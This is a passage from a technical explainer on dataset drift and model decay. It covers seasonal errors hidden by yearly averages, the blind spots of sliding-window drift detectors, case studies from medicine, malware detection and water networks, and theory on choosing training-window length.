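The longer history seems to have helped with the Pennsylvania data and the three datasets in the last row mainly because it contained more examples. Its advantage largely disappeared when the researchers cut it to the size of the recent window. The national COVID-19 data had plenty of examples and changed quickly, so recent data were more useful there.

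The cancer results instead came from threshold-type drift in how people recorded the disease. In 1988, American cancer registries added fields describing how far a tumour had spread, and in 2003 they removed them. Models trained only on the years with those fields then suddenly got worse, while models trained on the full history could still use older information.

Performance was fairly stable for intensive care, liver transplants and chest X-rays. This is evidence against assuming that every medical model declines quickly, but AUROC would not reveal a loss of calibration. The intensive-care and X-ray records also gave dates only to within three years, which would smooth out short-lived changes. The researchers tested all the data except the COVID-19 records by year, so those yearly results can't show whether a model fails every winter.

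Even the time-ordered test gave the cancer models data they could not have had in practice. A model "released" in 1990 was trained on the five-year survival of patients diagnosed that year, which nobody could have known before 1995.

### Malware detectors and shuffled dates

Malware changes faster than most diseases because its creators adapt to avoid detection. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two well-known detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 percent of them malicious. It measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malware a detector finds and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

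The two detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83 when the training and test apps were shuffled across dates, but only 0.58 and 0.32 when they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. Malware comes in families of similar programs. Shuffling puts members of almost every family in the training set, while in real use new families regularly appear after a detector is trained. The time-ordered detectors also learned from one year of apps instead of most of three, which may explain part of the gap.

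More recent work finds gaps of varying size. For sorting Android malware into types, *Better Call Graphs* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 74.9 percent with random splits and 56.4 percent with time-ordered ones. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports a milder decline for EMBER, an established classifier, whose F1 score fell from 0.948 on apps from mid-2023 to 0.905 on apps from the second half of 2024.

Testing a model on data from after its training period doesn't by itself make the test reliable. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, trained five detectors on one year of apps at a time and tested them on the next. On one dataset, a detector called MalScan had an average F1 score of 0.42 when trained on apps from 2015 and 0.83 when trained on apps from 2017. The researchers call this "temporal luck". A developer who tried only the 2017 split would have rated the detector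 about twice as highly as one who tried only the 2015 split.

The choice of apps also affected the scores. Over the same years, one of the detectors from the 2018 study averaged 0.88 on one dataset and 0.72 on another, although both followed the 2018 recommendations. A time-ordered test is better than a shuffled one, and several time-ordered tests with different starting dates are better than one.

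### Simulated ageing of 128 models

The medical and malware data contained some obvious upheavals. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) examines whether models also decline when the data show no such upheavals. It uses 32 datasets without abrupt changes in the outcome: flight delays at 15 American airports, the next day's closing prices of 11 stocks, patient delays at four clinics, and the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel.

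They fitted four types of model to each dataset: ridge regression (linear regression that limits the size of the coefficients), random forests, XGBoost and neural networks. All 128 combinations of model and dataset started out well, explaining about 70 to 90 percent of the variation in the outcome.

For every combination, the researchers ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each run, they chose a random release date $t_0$, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model again after a random delay $dT$. They then divided the later error by the error at release:

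$$E_{rel}(dT) = \frac{MSE(t_0 + dT)}{MSE(t_0)}.$$

$MSE$ is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. A value of 1 means no change. The delay $dT$ is the model's staleness, the time since it was last trained. Because the release dates were random, no single unusual period could determine the result.

Performance declined as the models aged in 91 percent of the 128 combinations. In the gradual pattern, error grew linearly or more slowly. In the explosive pattern, a model worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. One neural network remained accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data. In a third pattern, the typical error changed little but the errors became much more variable, which anyone monitoring only the median error could miss.

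For some airport and clinic datasets, the error rose and fell every 365 days, even though the outcomes showed no visible yearly pattern and the models predicted less than an hour ahead. The researchers also trained the same type of neural network on either three months or a full year of Basel weather data. With three months, the error followed a more regular cycle and reached higher peaks. This directly shows the harm from a short training window, though in only one dataset.

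The 91 percent figure is harder to apply elsewhere. The researchers do not define how large an increase in error counts as a decline, so the figure may include small ones. Airports and stocks supplied 26 of the 32 datasets. The same storms and airlines affect many airports, and the same market affects many stocks, so the datasets are far from 32 independent tests. The researchers also kept only combinations that started well, which made a decline more likely than an improvement.

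The measure is also relative. If the mean squared error doubles, the typical error grows by only about 41 percent, for example from 10 minutes to 14. All the models predicted quantities, and the study had no decision thresholds, so it can't show how many decisions would have changed. Tree-based models can't extend a trend, which could by itself explain some of the decline for the stocks.

Drift too subtle to see in a graph of the outcome can probably ruin one model and barely affect another. Vela and colleagues argue instead that model ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift, since some models stayed accurate while their data drifted and others failed on data that looked steady. But a fixed model's expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes. The researchers chose datasets without abrupt changes in the outcome, so the data could still contain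 slower changes, or changes in the inputs or in their relation to the outcome.

### When ranking holds up but decisions change

Even a hospital that tests its model on later patients can miss a decline if it relies on one metric. Zhan, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, developed a model for a hospital in Nanjing, China. They randomly split 928 operations from January 2023 to March 2024 into 650 for training and 278 for testing. They then applied the unchanged model to 152 patients from April to August 2024.

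| Measure | Random test set | Later patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Calibration intercept (ideally 0) | −0.03 | −1.23 |
| Calibration slope (ideally 1) | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| Patients with thirst whom the model flagged | 86% | 96% |
| Patients without thirst whom the model flagged | 19% | 43% |

The AUROC barely changed, but the predicted risks were now too high on average and too extreme. If the intercept and slope come from the same fitted line, a predicted risk of 90 percent corresponded to a true risk of about 51 percent. At the decision threshold of 50 percent, the model wrongly flagged 32 of the 75 patients who did not develop moderate or severe thirst.

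None of the model's six inputs differed significantly between the earlier and later patients, and neither did the frequency of thirst. Yet the model flagged 55 percent of the random test set and 70 percent of the later patients. A fixed model's outputs can change only if its inputs do, so the inputs must have changed in combination, or by amounts too small for separate tests to detect. Counting the alerts would have given a warning without requiring any outcome data.

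The exact figures are uncertain because the later group had only 152 patients from one hospital, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the slope, 0.45 to 0.79, still excludes the ideal value of 1. The later group also covers only five months, so the study can't separate a seasonal effect from a lasting one. The harm in this case was probably small, because an alert only prompts a nurse to check a patient's thirst sooner, and the model missed fewer thirsty patients than before.

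A larger study found a similar pattern over several years. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals. At one, the AUROC for sepsis was 0.963 in 2018 and 0.956 in 2021, and about 17 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis in both years, but alerts rose from 119 to 172 per 1,000 patients. The researchers think this happened because patient records contained more observations by then. At the other hospital, the sepsis alert rate stayed almost the same.

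The models' net benefit, a measure that weighs correct alerts against false ones, did not change significantly. This is partly because the measure gives false alarms little weight when the decision threshold is low. The first hospital's threshold for sepsis was about 2.7 percent, which makes sense if a missed case is about 36 times as harmful as a false alarm. On that basis, 53 extra false alarms are about as harmful as 1.5 missed cases. A nurse who has to respond to all 53 may consider them more harmful than that, particularly if frequent false alarms lead staff to ignore real ones.

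### How a yearly average hides a bad season

Averaging over time can hide a decline even when the metric is suitable and the outcomes are available. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions a month. It gets 3 percent wrong from September to May and 15 percent wrong from June to August. Over the year, it makes $9 \times 30 + 3 \times 150 = 720$ mistakes in 12,000 decisions, an error rate of 6 percent. An alarm set to go off when the yearly rate reaches 8 percent would stay silent, although summer decisions are five times as likely to be wrong as those in other months.

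If the model handles fewer cases in summer, the yearly average understates the summer error rate even more. With 400 decisions in each summer month, the yearly error rate would be only 4.4 percent, while the people affected in summer would still face an error rate of 15 percent.

A twelve-month moving average hides the problem because every twelve-month period contains exactly one summer. In the version with 1,000 decisions every month, the average is always 6 percent. Monthly figures would show the problem, but delayed outcomes can make it appear at the wrong time of year. The last column of the table shows the newest monthly figure available if outcomes take six months to arrive.

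| Month | Actual error rate | Average over twelve months | Newest monthly figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| April | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| July | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| October | 3% | 6% | 3% |

The model performs worst in July, but the newest figure available then is from January and looks excellent. The bad summer figures appear from December to February, when an engineer testing the model on current cases would find it working well.

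## Why recurring errors are harder to diagnose than lasting ones

When someone notices that a model is making more mistakes, they still have to work out what changed and whether the change will last. They can study a lasting error for as long as they need, but a seasonal one may disappear before they start. Drift-detection software can also miss seasonal errors.

### The pandemic as a change with a date

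Threshold-type drift is the easiest kind to investigate because it has a clear before and after. For many models, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 separated the two periods. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They aligned the records of 24 hospitals by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

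| Time from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks before | 10,302 | 881 | 9% |
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with alerts had stayed at 9 or 10 percent for two months, then more than doubled within three weeks and remained high. The problem was therefore still present when nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts and the university paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived.

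The date also narrowed down the causes. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share. But the cancellations can't explain why alerts rose 43 percent while the number of patients fell 35 percent, which suggests the new disease was a cause. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

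Even a change this large can be missed if the period examined is too long. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts deaths at seven Toronto hospitals. The researchers found no shift when they tested the pandemic data as a whole, but when they examined 14 days at a time, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. The same method dated two earlier changes in how often one hospital ordered certain blood tests. But a known change isn't always important. The researchers detected no shift in the data when two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage in February 2015.

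The pandemic was only partly threshold-type drift, because some of its effects faded. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes an abrupt change in one hospital's surgical data that partly reversed after several months. Planned operations fell and patients were sicker during the first wave, but the figures had almost returned to their earlier levels after the second. Anaesthetists, however, kept recording patients' physical condition more carefully than before the pandemic.

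### When the error disappears before the inquiry

The model described earlier gets 15 percent of its decisions wrong from June to August and 3 percent wrong in other months. Complaints build up in July, and a team starts investigating in September. The team tests the model on current cases, finds 3 percent wrong, and may conclude that the complaints were exaggerated. If a lasting change had caused the errors, the team would have found them in any month it tested.

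Once summer ends, the team can still examine July's cases if someone kept the inputs, predictions and outcomes, but it can't test a repair on live cases until the next summer. An engineer working on a lasting error can change one thing at a time and see whether the error goes away, but for a summer error these tests are possible only three months a year.

A repair made as the season ends is especially misleading because the errors would fall even if it did nothing. Suppose the team retrains the model in late August and the error rate falls from 15 to 3 percent in September. To find out whether the retraining helped, the team would have to run the old model on the same September cases. If it also gets 3 percent wrong, the improvement came from the season. A team that skips this check may close the case and face the same errors the next June.

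*The Window Dilemma* similarly argues that if a model improves after a drift detector's alarm leads to retraining, this does not show that the alarm had found real drift. Detectors that raise more alarms tend to produce more accurate models, up to a point, probably because each alarm leads to retraining on recent data. Such retraining often helps even if nothing has changed. In the study's tests on 11 datasets, ordinary methods without a drift detector often did better than those with one.

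A single bad summer is also hard to diagnose because a heatwave, a faulty sensor, a new group of customers or the season itself could have caused it. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) notes that recurring anomalies can look like the start of a new normal, while a normal seasonal pattern may be common for a few weeks but rare in the record as a whole.

Drift monitors can also raise alarms by chance. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on data without drift. The population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring, compares the histogram of each input with an earlier one. With its usual alarm limit and 50 records a day, it raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on about 12 days, and with 300 on none. Another common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, averaged less than one false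 alarm a month at every sample size. After 12 false alarms in a month, an engineer has good reason to ignore the next alarm, even if it marks the start of a real seasonal error.

### How a two-window drift detector works

Many drift detectors compare data from two periods. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose a reference window and a current window.
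2. Summarize the data in each, for example as a histogram.
3. Calculate how far apart the two summaries are.
4. Convert that distance to a standard scale, and raise an alarm if it passes a set limit.

The scale is often a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both windows came from the same distribution. A small p-value, such as 0.01, suggests drift. The detector repeats the procedure as new data arrive.

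The current window usually has a fixed length and slides forward in time. The reference window can stay on the same early period, grow to cover everything up to the current window, or slide along just behind it.

These choices affect what the detector can find. For example, a detector might compare average daily electricity use in two adjacent one-year windows as they slide through the records of a town where a new factory permanently adds 30 units a day. The difference between the averages climbs to 30 units as the boundary between the windows reaches the factory's opening date, so the peak marks that date. The difference then falls to zero over the next year, by which time both windows contain only the new level. If daily use instead grows by one unit every month, the difference is always 12 units and has no peak to mark a date.

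Each summary describes a whole window, so changes inside it can average out. Hinder and colleagues warn that an unsuitable choice of windows can hide drift. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that this isn't a problem in practice, but seasonal data are an important exception.

### Cycles that match the window

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out exactly which changes disappear. Let $f(t)$ be the probability that a record from time $t$ has some property, such as coming from a patient with influenza. For two adjacent sliding windows of length $l$, they proved that

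$$\int_{t-l}^{t} f(s)\,ds = \int_{t}^{t+l} f(s)\,ds \ \text{ for every } t$$

if and only if

$$f(t) = f(t+l) \ \text{ for every } t.$$

In other words, the detector finds no change if and only if every change in the data repeats with period $l$. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so that chance differences vanish, and a distance measure that is zero only for identical distributions.

If a pattern repeats every year, any one-year window covers each season once, whatever its starting date. All such windows therefore have the same contents in a different order, and because the detector ignores order, it detects no change between them.

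Suppose influenza accounts for 30 percent of a clinic's patients in winter, 10 percent in spring, 2 percent in summer and 10 percent in autumn, and that the clinic sees the same number of patients each season. The table shows influenza's average share of patients in the windows before and after each possible boundary.

| Boundary at the start of | Half-year windows (before, after) | One-year windows (before, after) |
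|---|---|---|
| Winter | 6%, 20% | 13%, 13% |
| Spring | 20%, 6% | 13%, 13% |
| Summer | 20%, 6% | 13%, 13% |
| Autumn | 6%, 20% | 13%, 13% |

Each half-year window differs from the next by 14 points, but the one-year windows do not differ. A detector using one-year windows would therefore report no change, even though influenza is fifteen times as common in winter as in summer.

Proving the other direction of the theorem, that only such repeating changes escape, takes one more step. When both one-year windows move forward by a season, the earlier window loses one winter and gains the next, and the later window does the same a year further on. If the two totals are equal before and after the move, the change from the first winter to the second must equal the change from the second to the third. The share in winter therefore changes by the same amount every year. A share must stay between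 0 and 100 percent, so it can't keep rising or falling by the same amount forever, and the yearly change must be zero.

A growing seasonal swing can also escape detection for a few years, though not forever. Suppose the quarterly shares, starting with winter, are 30, 10, 2 and 10 percent in the first year, 31, 10, 1 and 10 in the second, and 32, 10, 0 and 10 in the third. Every pair of adjacent one-year windows still has equal averages, so the winters get worse each year without triggering an alarm. The pattern can't continue after the third year because the summer share can't fall below zero.

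A cycle is more likely to match the window exactly than it may seem, because people tend to choose windows of a day, a week or a year for convenience, and the most common cycles have those same lengths. A window that contains several whole cycles also hides them, so a one-week window hides a daily pattern.

### Fixed and growing reference windows

A detector that compares a one-year current window with a fixed reference window misses a yearly pattern only if the reference data have the same overall mix as a full year. In the clinic example, the influenza share is 13 percent in every year, so a detector whose reference window covers the whole first year raises no alarm. If the reference window covers only the first winter and spring, its influenza share is 20 percent, and the detector raises an alarm at every comparison. An investigator could easily mistake this for threshold-type drift, although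 the clinic's yearly pattern hasn't changed.

A detector with a growing reference window catches a repeating change because the window usually contains an incomplete cycle. After five seasons, starting and ending with winter, the window's influenza share is 16.4 percent, compared with 13 percent in the next year. After 21 seasons, the window's share has fallen to 13.8 percent, and the detector needs far more data to distinguish the smaller difference from chance. In theory, the detector misses a change only if the change occurs entirely within the initial reference period and leaves that period's average equal to the later, constant level.

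Hinder and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial streams of 1,000 records, using a current window of 100 records. In each of 500 runs, they recorded the smallest p-value from the comparisons. The table shows the results for a pattern that repeated every 100 records, the same length as the current window.

| Reference window | Smallest p-value (10th to 90th percentile of runs) |
|---|---|
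| Sliding, 100 records | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Fixed, first 100 records | 0.28 to 0.63 |
| Fixed, first 150 records | 0.00 |
| Growing, from 100 records | 0.00 |
| Growing, from 150 records | 0.00 |

In the first two rows, the smallest p-value in a typical run was far above a usual alarm threshold such as 0.05. With so many comparisons, random data without drift would probably have produced a smaller p-value, so the repeating pattern looked more stable than data with no drift. The results matched the theory across all the patterns and windows tested, with one exception.

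Combining detectors reduces the problem, because a change goes undetected only if all of them miss it. Sliding windows of nine and twelve months together miss only patterns that repeat both every nine months and every twelve, such as a three-month cycle.

Another type of detector avoids the problem by testing whether the data within a single window depend on when they arrived. In a one-year window of the clinic's records, influenza cases cluster in winter, so the detector finds drift. But an alarm about winter influenza is of little use to people who already expect it, and it may distract them from a change they don't expect.

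### Using the blind spot to find water leaks

When a cycle is normal, an operator may want a detector that doesn't detect it. Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer (2024), in *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages*, applied this idea to water pipes. A leak lowers the pressure until someone repairs it, so it is threshold-type drift. But pressure also varies between day and night, between weekdays and weekends, and with the seasons.

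The researchers simulated a year of readings from 29 pressure sensors in a network modelled on part of the old town of Limassol, Cyprus. They used a simulation because the exact starting dates of leaks in real networks are unknown. They slid two adjacent windows through the readings and varied the windows' length. Hinder and colleagues later added the result for windows of six and a half days.

| Length of each window | What the comparison mainly showed |
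|---|---|
| 1 day | Weekends |
| 6½ days | Strong swings from the weekly cycle |
| 1 week | The leak |
| 2 weeks or more | The change of season |

One-day windows hide the difference between day and night but not between Friday and Saturday. One-week windows hide both the daily and weekly cycles. Two-week windows do too, but the season changes more between two-week windows than between one-week windows, and this change was larger than the effect of the leak. The window length has to match the weekly cycle closely, because the cycle reappeared when windows were only half a day short of a week.

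Some detectors train a classifier to predict which of two time windows a reading came from, and report drift if it does better than chance. With one-week windows, these detectors reliably found leaks only 7 millimetres wide if the boundary between the windows fell exactly when the leak began. One version could find leaks this small five days after they started. A detector that searched within a single window did worse, because the choice of window length did not remove the daily and weekly cycles.

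Vaquet and colleagues also tried to detect leaks from the errors of models that predict pressure. Models that forecast the next reading did little better than chance on small leaks, because their predictions stayed almost as accurate after the leak began. The one-week comparison worked because the researchers already knew which cycles to expect. An operator who didn't know about the weekly cycle could have mistaken each weekend's change for a fault.

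### Airline data by day and by week

Webb and colleagues' airline records show the same effect of window length in real data. The mix of flights followed a weekly cycle in the first two weeks, so a detector with one-day windows would have found repeated drift, while one with one-week windows would have found almost none.

The weekly comparison also detected when the pattern broke down in the following two weeks. It pointed to different causes, mainly changes in the airports and the lengths of flights, whereas most of the day-to-day change was in the times of flights. The longer windows cancelled the routine weekly pattern, which made a different change easier to see.

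Neither comparison of the inputs would have shown how punctuality was changing. The share of flights that arrived on time changed substantially from week to week at first and hardly at all later, the reverse of the pattern in the inputs. A weekly detector that monitored only the inputs would have missed the changes in punctuality, then raised an alarm once punctuality had settled.

### An alarm at every change of season

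Other detectors react to every season when the reference data cover only part of the year, or when they compare a single month with a full year. In *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) report running into both problems while building DriftVis, a program that measures drift and displays it for an analyst.

A test of DriftVis used daily weather records from an American air force base. A logistic regression predicted whether it would rain, and its first version was trained only on data from June to August 1949. DriftVis compared inputs from recent days with the training data, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. A weather expert watched the results and adapted the model when the distance rose.

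The distance reached 0.2 on 15 September, as cooler days arrived. The expert added a component trained on similar days, and the distance fell. It reached 0.2 again on 2 November and 0.15 on 11 December, and each time the expert added more data from the new season. A rise in April was a false alarm, because the program had grouped some days wrongly. Once the training data covered all four seasons, the distance stayed at or below about 0.1 until July 1950, and below 0.1 from then through 1951.

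The three alarms of 1949 correctly flagged weather that was missing from the model's training data, but they contained no information about whether summer conditions would return. The only way to find out was to wait for the next summer. Until then, someone who saw only the alarms could have concluded that the climate at the base was changing rapidly.

Full coverage in the training data does not by itself stop the false alarms. Yang and colleagues explain that if the training data cover a year and the current data cover one month, the distance is large because the other eleven months are missing from the current data. The model may still work well, since it has learned from that month before. Their solution sorts the data into clusters of similar days and compares current days only with training days in the same cluster:

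$$D_t = \sum_i \frac{n_{t,i}}{n_t}\, d_i.$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of current days, $n_{t,i}$ is the number of those in cluster $i$, and $d_i$ is the distance between the current and training days in that cluster, or 1 if the cluster has no training days. A cold January day then counts as drift only if it differs from the cold days in the training data.

A low distance didn't guarantee accurate forecasts. The version of the model from the end of the first year was 77 percent accurate in that year but only 72 and 73 percent accurate in the next two. DriftVis compares only the inputs, so it can't detect concept drift.

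Oda (2026) argues in *What Changed?* that this kind of limitation affects the two main families of detectors. Detectors that monitor a model's errors treat every alarm as concept drift, even when only the inputs have changed. Detectors that monitor the inputs can report only covariate drift and miss pure concept drift. The difference matters because concept drift calls for retraining, while retraining in response to covariate drift can waste effort and worsen calibration.

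Oda's alternative identifies the type of drift and shows when earlier conditions return. It made no mistakes in 40 runs on artificial data, but with so few runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 9 percent. It can recognize a return only if the earlier conditions are in the record.

### Comparing each season with the same season in other years

A more direct method is to compare each Christmas with other Christmases. Koumar and colleagues did this with their long record of Czech network traffic. They calculated the expected traffic for each yearly cycle using only the other cycles. They then divided the size of each departure from that expectation by the usual variation to get a score, $|z|$.

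Christmas and the summer vacation, which would otherwise have set off the largest alarms, typically scored only about 0.5 to 1.2. Two events that did not repeat scored higher, with a partial failure of the monitoring equipment in May and June 2024 reaching 3.0 and the change to the universities' shared Wi-Fi service in November 2023 reaching 5.6. Someone watching a single measure could have missed one of them, because the failure was clearest in the volume of data and the Wi-Fi change was clearest in the number of active addresses.

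The test is encouraging, but it included only two unusual events. The equipment failure cut recorded traffic to about 43 percent of its normal level, yet its score only just reached 3, a common threshold for raising an alarm. A shorter or milder fault could have been mistaken for ordinary variation. The researchers also looked back over the whole record and used later years to estimate the expected traffic for November 2023, so nobody could have calculated the score for that month when the Wi-Fi service changed.

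This comparison needs at least two complete cycles, and two are barely enough to diagnose a recurring error. Suppose a model has one bad month a year for reasons unrelated to the season, so that any month is equally likely. The chance that the second bad month falls in the same calendar month as the first is 1 in 12. If the investigator also counts the month before or after as a match, the chance rises to 1 in 4, so two bad summers are only moderate evidence of a seasonal fault. Over three years, the chance that all three bad months fall in the same calendar month is 1 in 144.

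Collecting this evidence takes two or three weeks for a weekly cycle but years for a yearly one, unless the organization has older records on which it can run the model. Without those records, the model will have made wrong decisions in a second season before anyone has good reason to call the fault seasonal.

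## How the speed and extent of change set the number of wrong decisions

The number of wrong decisions depends on how far the data have moved from the training data, how fast they are moving, and how long the model goes uncorrected. A small error that lasts for a year can cause more wrong decisions than a large one corrected within days. The extent and speed of change also affect how much past data a new model should learn from.

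### Measuring extent and speed

Researchers often measure extent with the total variation distance. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, it is

$$d_{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|,$$

where $A$ can be any group of cases, such as patients over 60 with a fever, and "sup" means the largest value over all such groups. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

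In the clinic described earlier, 30 percent of patients have influenza in winter and 2 percent in summer. If the records show only whether each patient had influenza, the distance between the two seasons is 0.28. Adding details such as age or temperature can increase the distance but never reduce it.

The distance also measures how well someone could guess which of two periods a record came from. If a record is equally likely to come from winter or summer, the best possible guesser names the right season with probability $(1 + d_{TV})/2$. In the clinic this probability is 64 percent, and the guesser achieves it by answering "winter" for every influenza patient and "summer" for everyone else.

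Speed is the distance the data distribution moves per unit of time or per example. *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) used this definition in an early analysis of how well a program can learn while its data keep changing.

Multiplying speed by time gives only an upper limit on the extent of change, because the change may reverse. Over a year, the clinic's influenza share goes from 30 percent to 10, 2, 10 and back to 30. These movements total 56 points, but the share is never more than 28 points from its winter value. A trend of the same speed would keep moving the share away from that value.

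*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives an extreme example, in which the correct answers change in two small groups of cases at alternate steps. The distribution moves by the same amount $\Delta$ at almost every step, yet none of its earlier positions is more than $\Delta$ away from its latest one.

A single figure for speed can also mislead when data fluctuate a lot from day to day but move slowly over the years. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026) therefore limits the distance between the data distributions at times $t$ and $u$ to $L|t-u|^\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1, $L$ is the maximum speed. If $\alpha$ is ½, the limit doubles when the time between $t$ and $u$ quadruples.

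### How much a fixed model's error can rise

The cases that a model gets wrong are themselves a group. If $A$ is that group, the error rate at time $t$ is $R_t = P_t(A)$, and the definition of total variation distance gives

$$|R_u - R_t| \le d_{TV}(P_t, P_u).$$

If a model gets 3 percent of cases wrong and the data then move by a distance of 0.05, its error rate can't exceed 8 percent. The same reasoning works when some mistakes are worse than others. Baranovski notes that if the loss from a decision lies between 0 and $M$, the average loss can change by at most $M$ times the distance.

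A model that always predicts "no influenza" reaches this limit. It is wrong for 2 percent of the clinic's patients in summer and 30 percent in winter, a rise of 28 points, which equals the distance between the seasons.

The error rate often rises far less than the limit allows. For the app that names garden birds, the total variation distance between June and January photographs is close to 1, because leaves and snow reveal the season in most of them. The limit then allows almost any error rate, but a good app may name the birds about equally well in both months. Total variation distance includes every difference in the data, even background differences that the model can safely ignore. Vela and colleagues likewise found that some models stay accurate while their data drift.

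In *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012) criticize the closely related $L_1$ distance for this reason. They add that nobody can estimate it accurately and efficiently from a limited sample. They use a measure called discrepancy instead:

$$\mathrm{disc}(P, Q) = \sup_{h \in H} |R_P(h) - R_Q(h)|.$$

Here $H$ is the family of models the developer chooses from, such as all straight-line rules, and $R_P(h)$ is the error rate of model $h$ on data from $P$. If June and January photographs differed only in details that no model in the family used, the discrepancy would be 0 even though the total variation distance was 1.

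Discrepancy is still a worst-case measure, because it reflects whichever model in the family the change affects most. The model in use may be affected much less. Mohri and Muñoz Medina also define a version that researchers can estimate without knowing any outcomes, but it depends only on the inputs, so it can't detect pure concept drift.

### How much past data to use

A developer who retrains a model must choose how far back the training window goes. A longer window contains more examples, which reduces errors due to chance, but the older examples come from a distribution that has since changed.

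Suppose the developer uses the latest $m$ examples and the distribution moves by at most $\Delta$ with each new example. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the model family, a measure of its complexity. It is the largest number of cases, suitably chosen, for which the family can fit every combination of yes and no answers. For rules that compare a weighted sum of nine inputs with a cutoff, $d$ is 10.

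The error due to chance is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, which means that it shrinks in this proportion but the formula leaves out a constant factor. The examples in the window are on average about $m/2$ steps old, so drift contributes up to about $\Delta m/2$. The excess error, compared with the best model in the family for current data, is then roughly

$$E(m) = \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + \frac{\Delta m}{2}.$$

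At the best window length, adding one more example reduces the first term by exactly as much as it increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{\sqrt{d}}{2m^{3/2}} + \frac{\Delta}{2} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{d^{1/3}}{\Delta^{2/3}}.$$

Substituting this back gives an excess error of $1.5\,(d\Delta)^{1/3}$.

For $d = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.00001$, the best window contains about 4,640 examples, which a clinic recording 20 a day would collect in 232 days. The table compares this window with others, in percentage points.

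| Training window | Error due to chance | Error due to drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12.9 | 0.3 | 13.2 |
| 232 days | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| 1 year | 3.7 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 3 years | 2.1 | 11.0 | 13.1 |

The number of days depends heavily on the constants that the formula leaves out. For example, Mohri and Muñoz Medina's bound includes the drift term twice, once for the chosen model and once for the best model it is compared with. Doubling the drift term alone shrinks the best window in this example to 146 days.

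The best window also depends on how quickly examples arrive. If the distribution changes at the same daily rate but the clinic records 160 examples a day instead of 20, the best window falls from 232 days to 116. A large hospital can therefore use a shorter window than a small one, because it collects enough examples sooner.

### What the theorems guarantee

The cube root in this result reflects a real limit, not just the simple derivation. Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, proved that a program can guarantee an excess error below $\varepsilon$ only if the drift per example is at most of order $\varepsilon^3/d$. They also showed that a slightly slower drift is enough. The data would have to change about eight times more slowly for a program to halve its guaranteed limit on excess error.

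The guarantee is better when a rule determines every outcome without noise. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies the case in which that rule changes gradually while the distribution of inputs stays the same. The excess error is then of order $\sqrt{d\Delta}$, apart from logarithmic factors. In the example above, this is 1 percentage point, compared with 4.6 points for $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$. Few medical or lending decisions are this predictable, since two patients with identical records can have different outcomes.

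These formulas require a developer to know $\Delta$, which is rarely possible. Hanneke and colleagues avoid this by extending the window into the past for as long as some model in the family fits it with few mistakes. Mazzetto and Upfal start with the newest example and keep doubling the window. At each step, they compare the latest $r$ examples with the latest $2r$ and stop when the difference is too large to be due to chance. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window could guarantee, apart from a very small extra term.

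Mazzetto and Upfal's method can be hard to carry out, because computing the exact difference between two windows is impractical for many kinds of model. Both methods also use an unbroken window of data ending at the present. If the season changes sharply, the window will probably go back only as far as that change and leave out data from the same season of the previous year.

### When fast drift meets a yearly cycle

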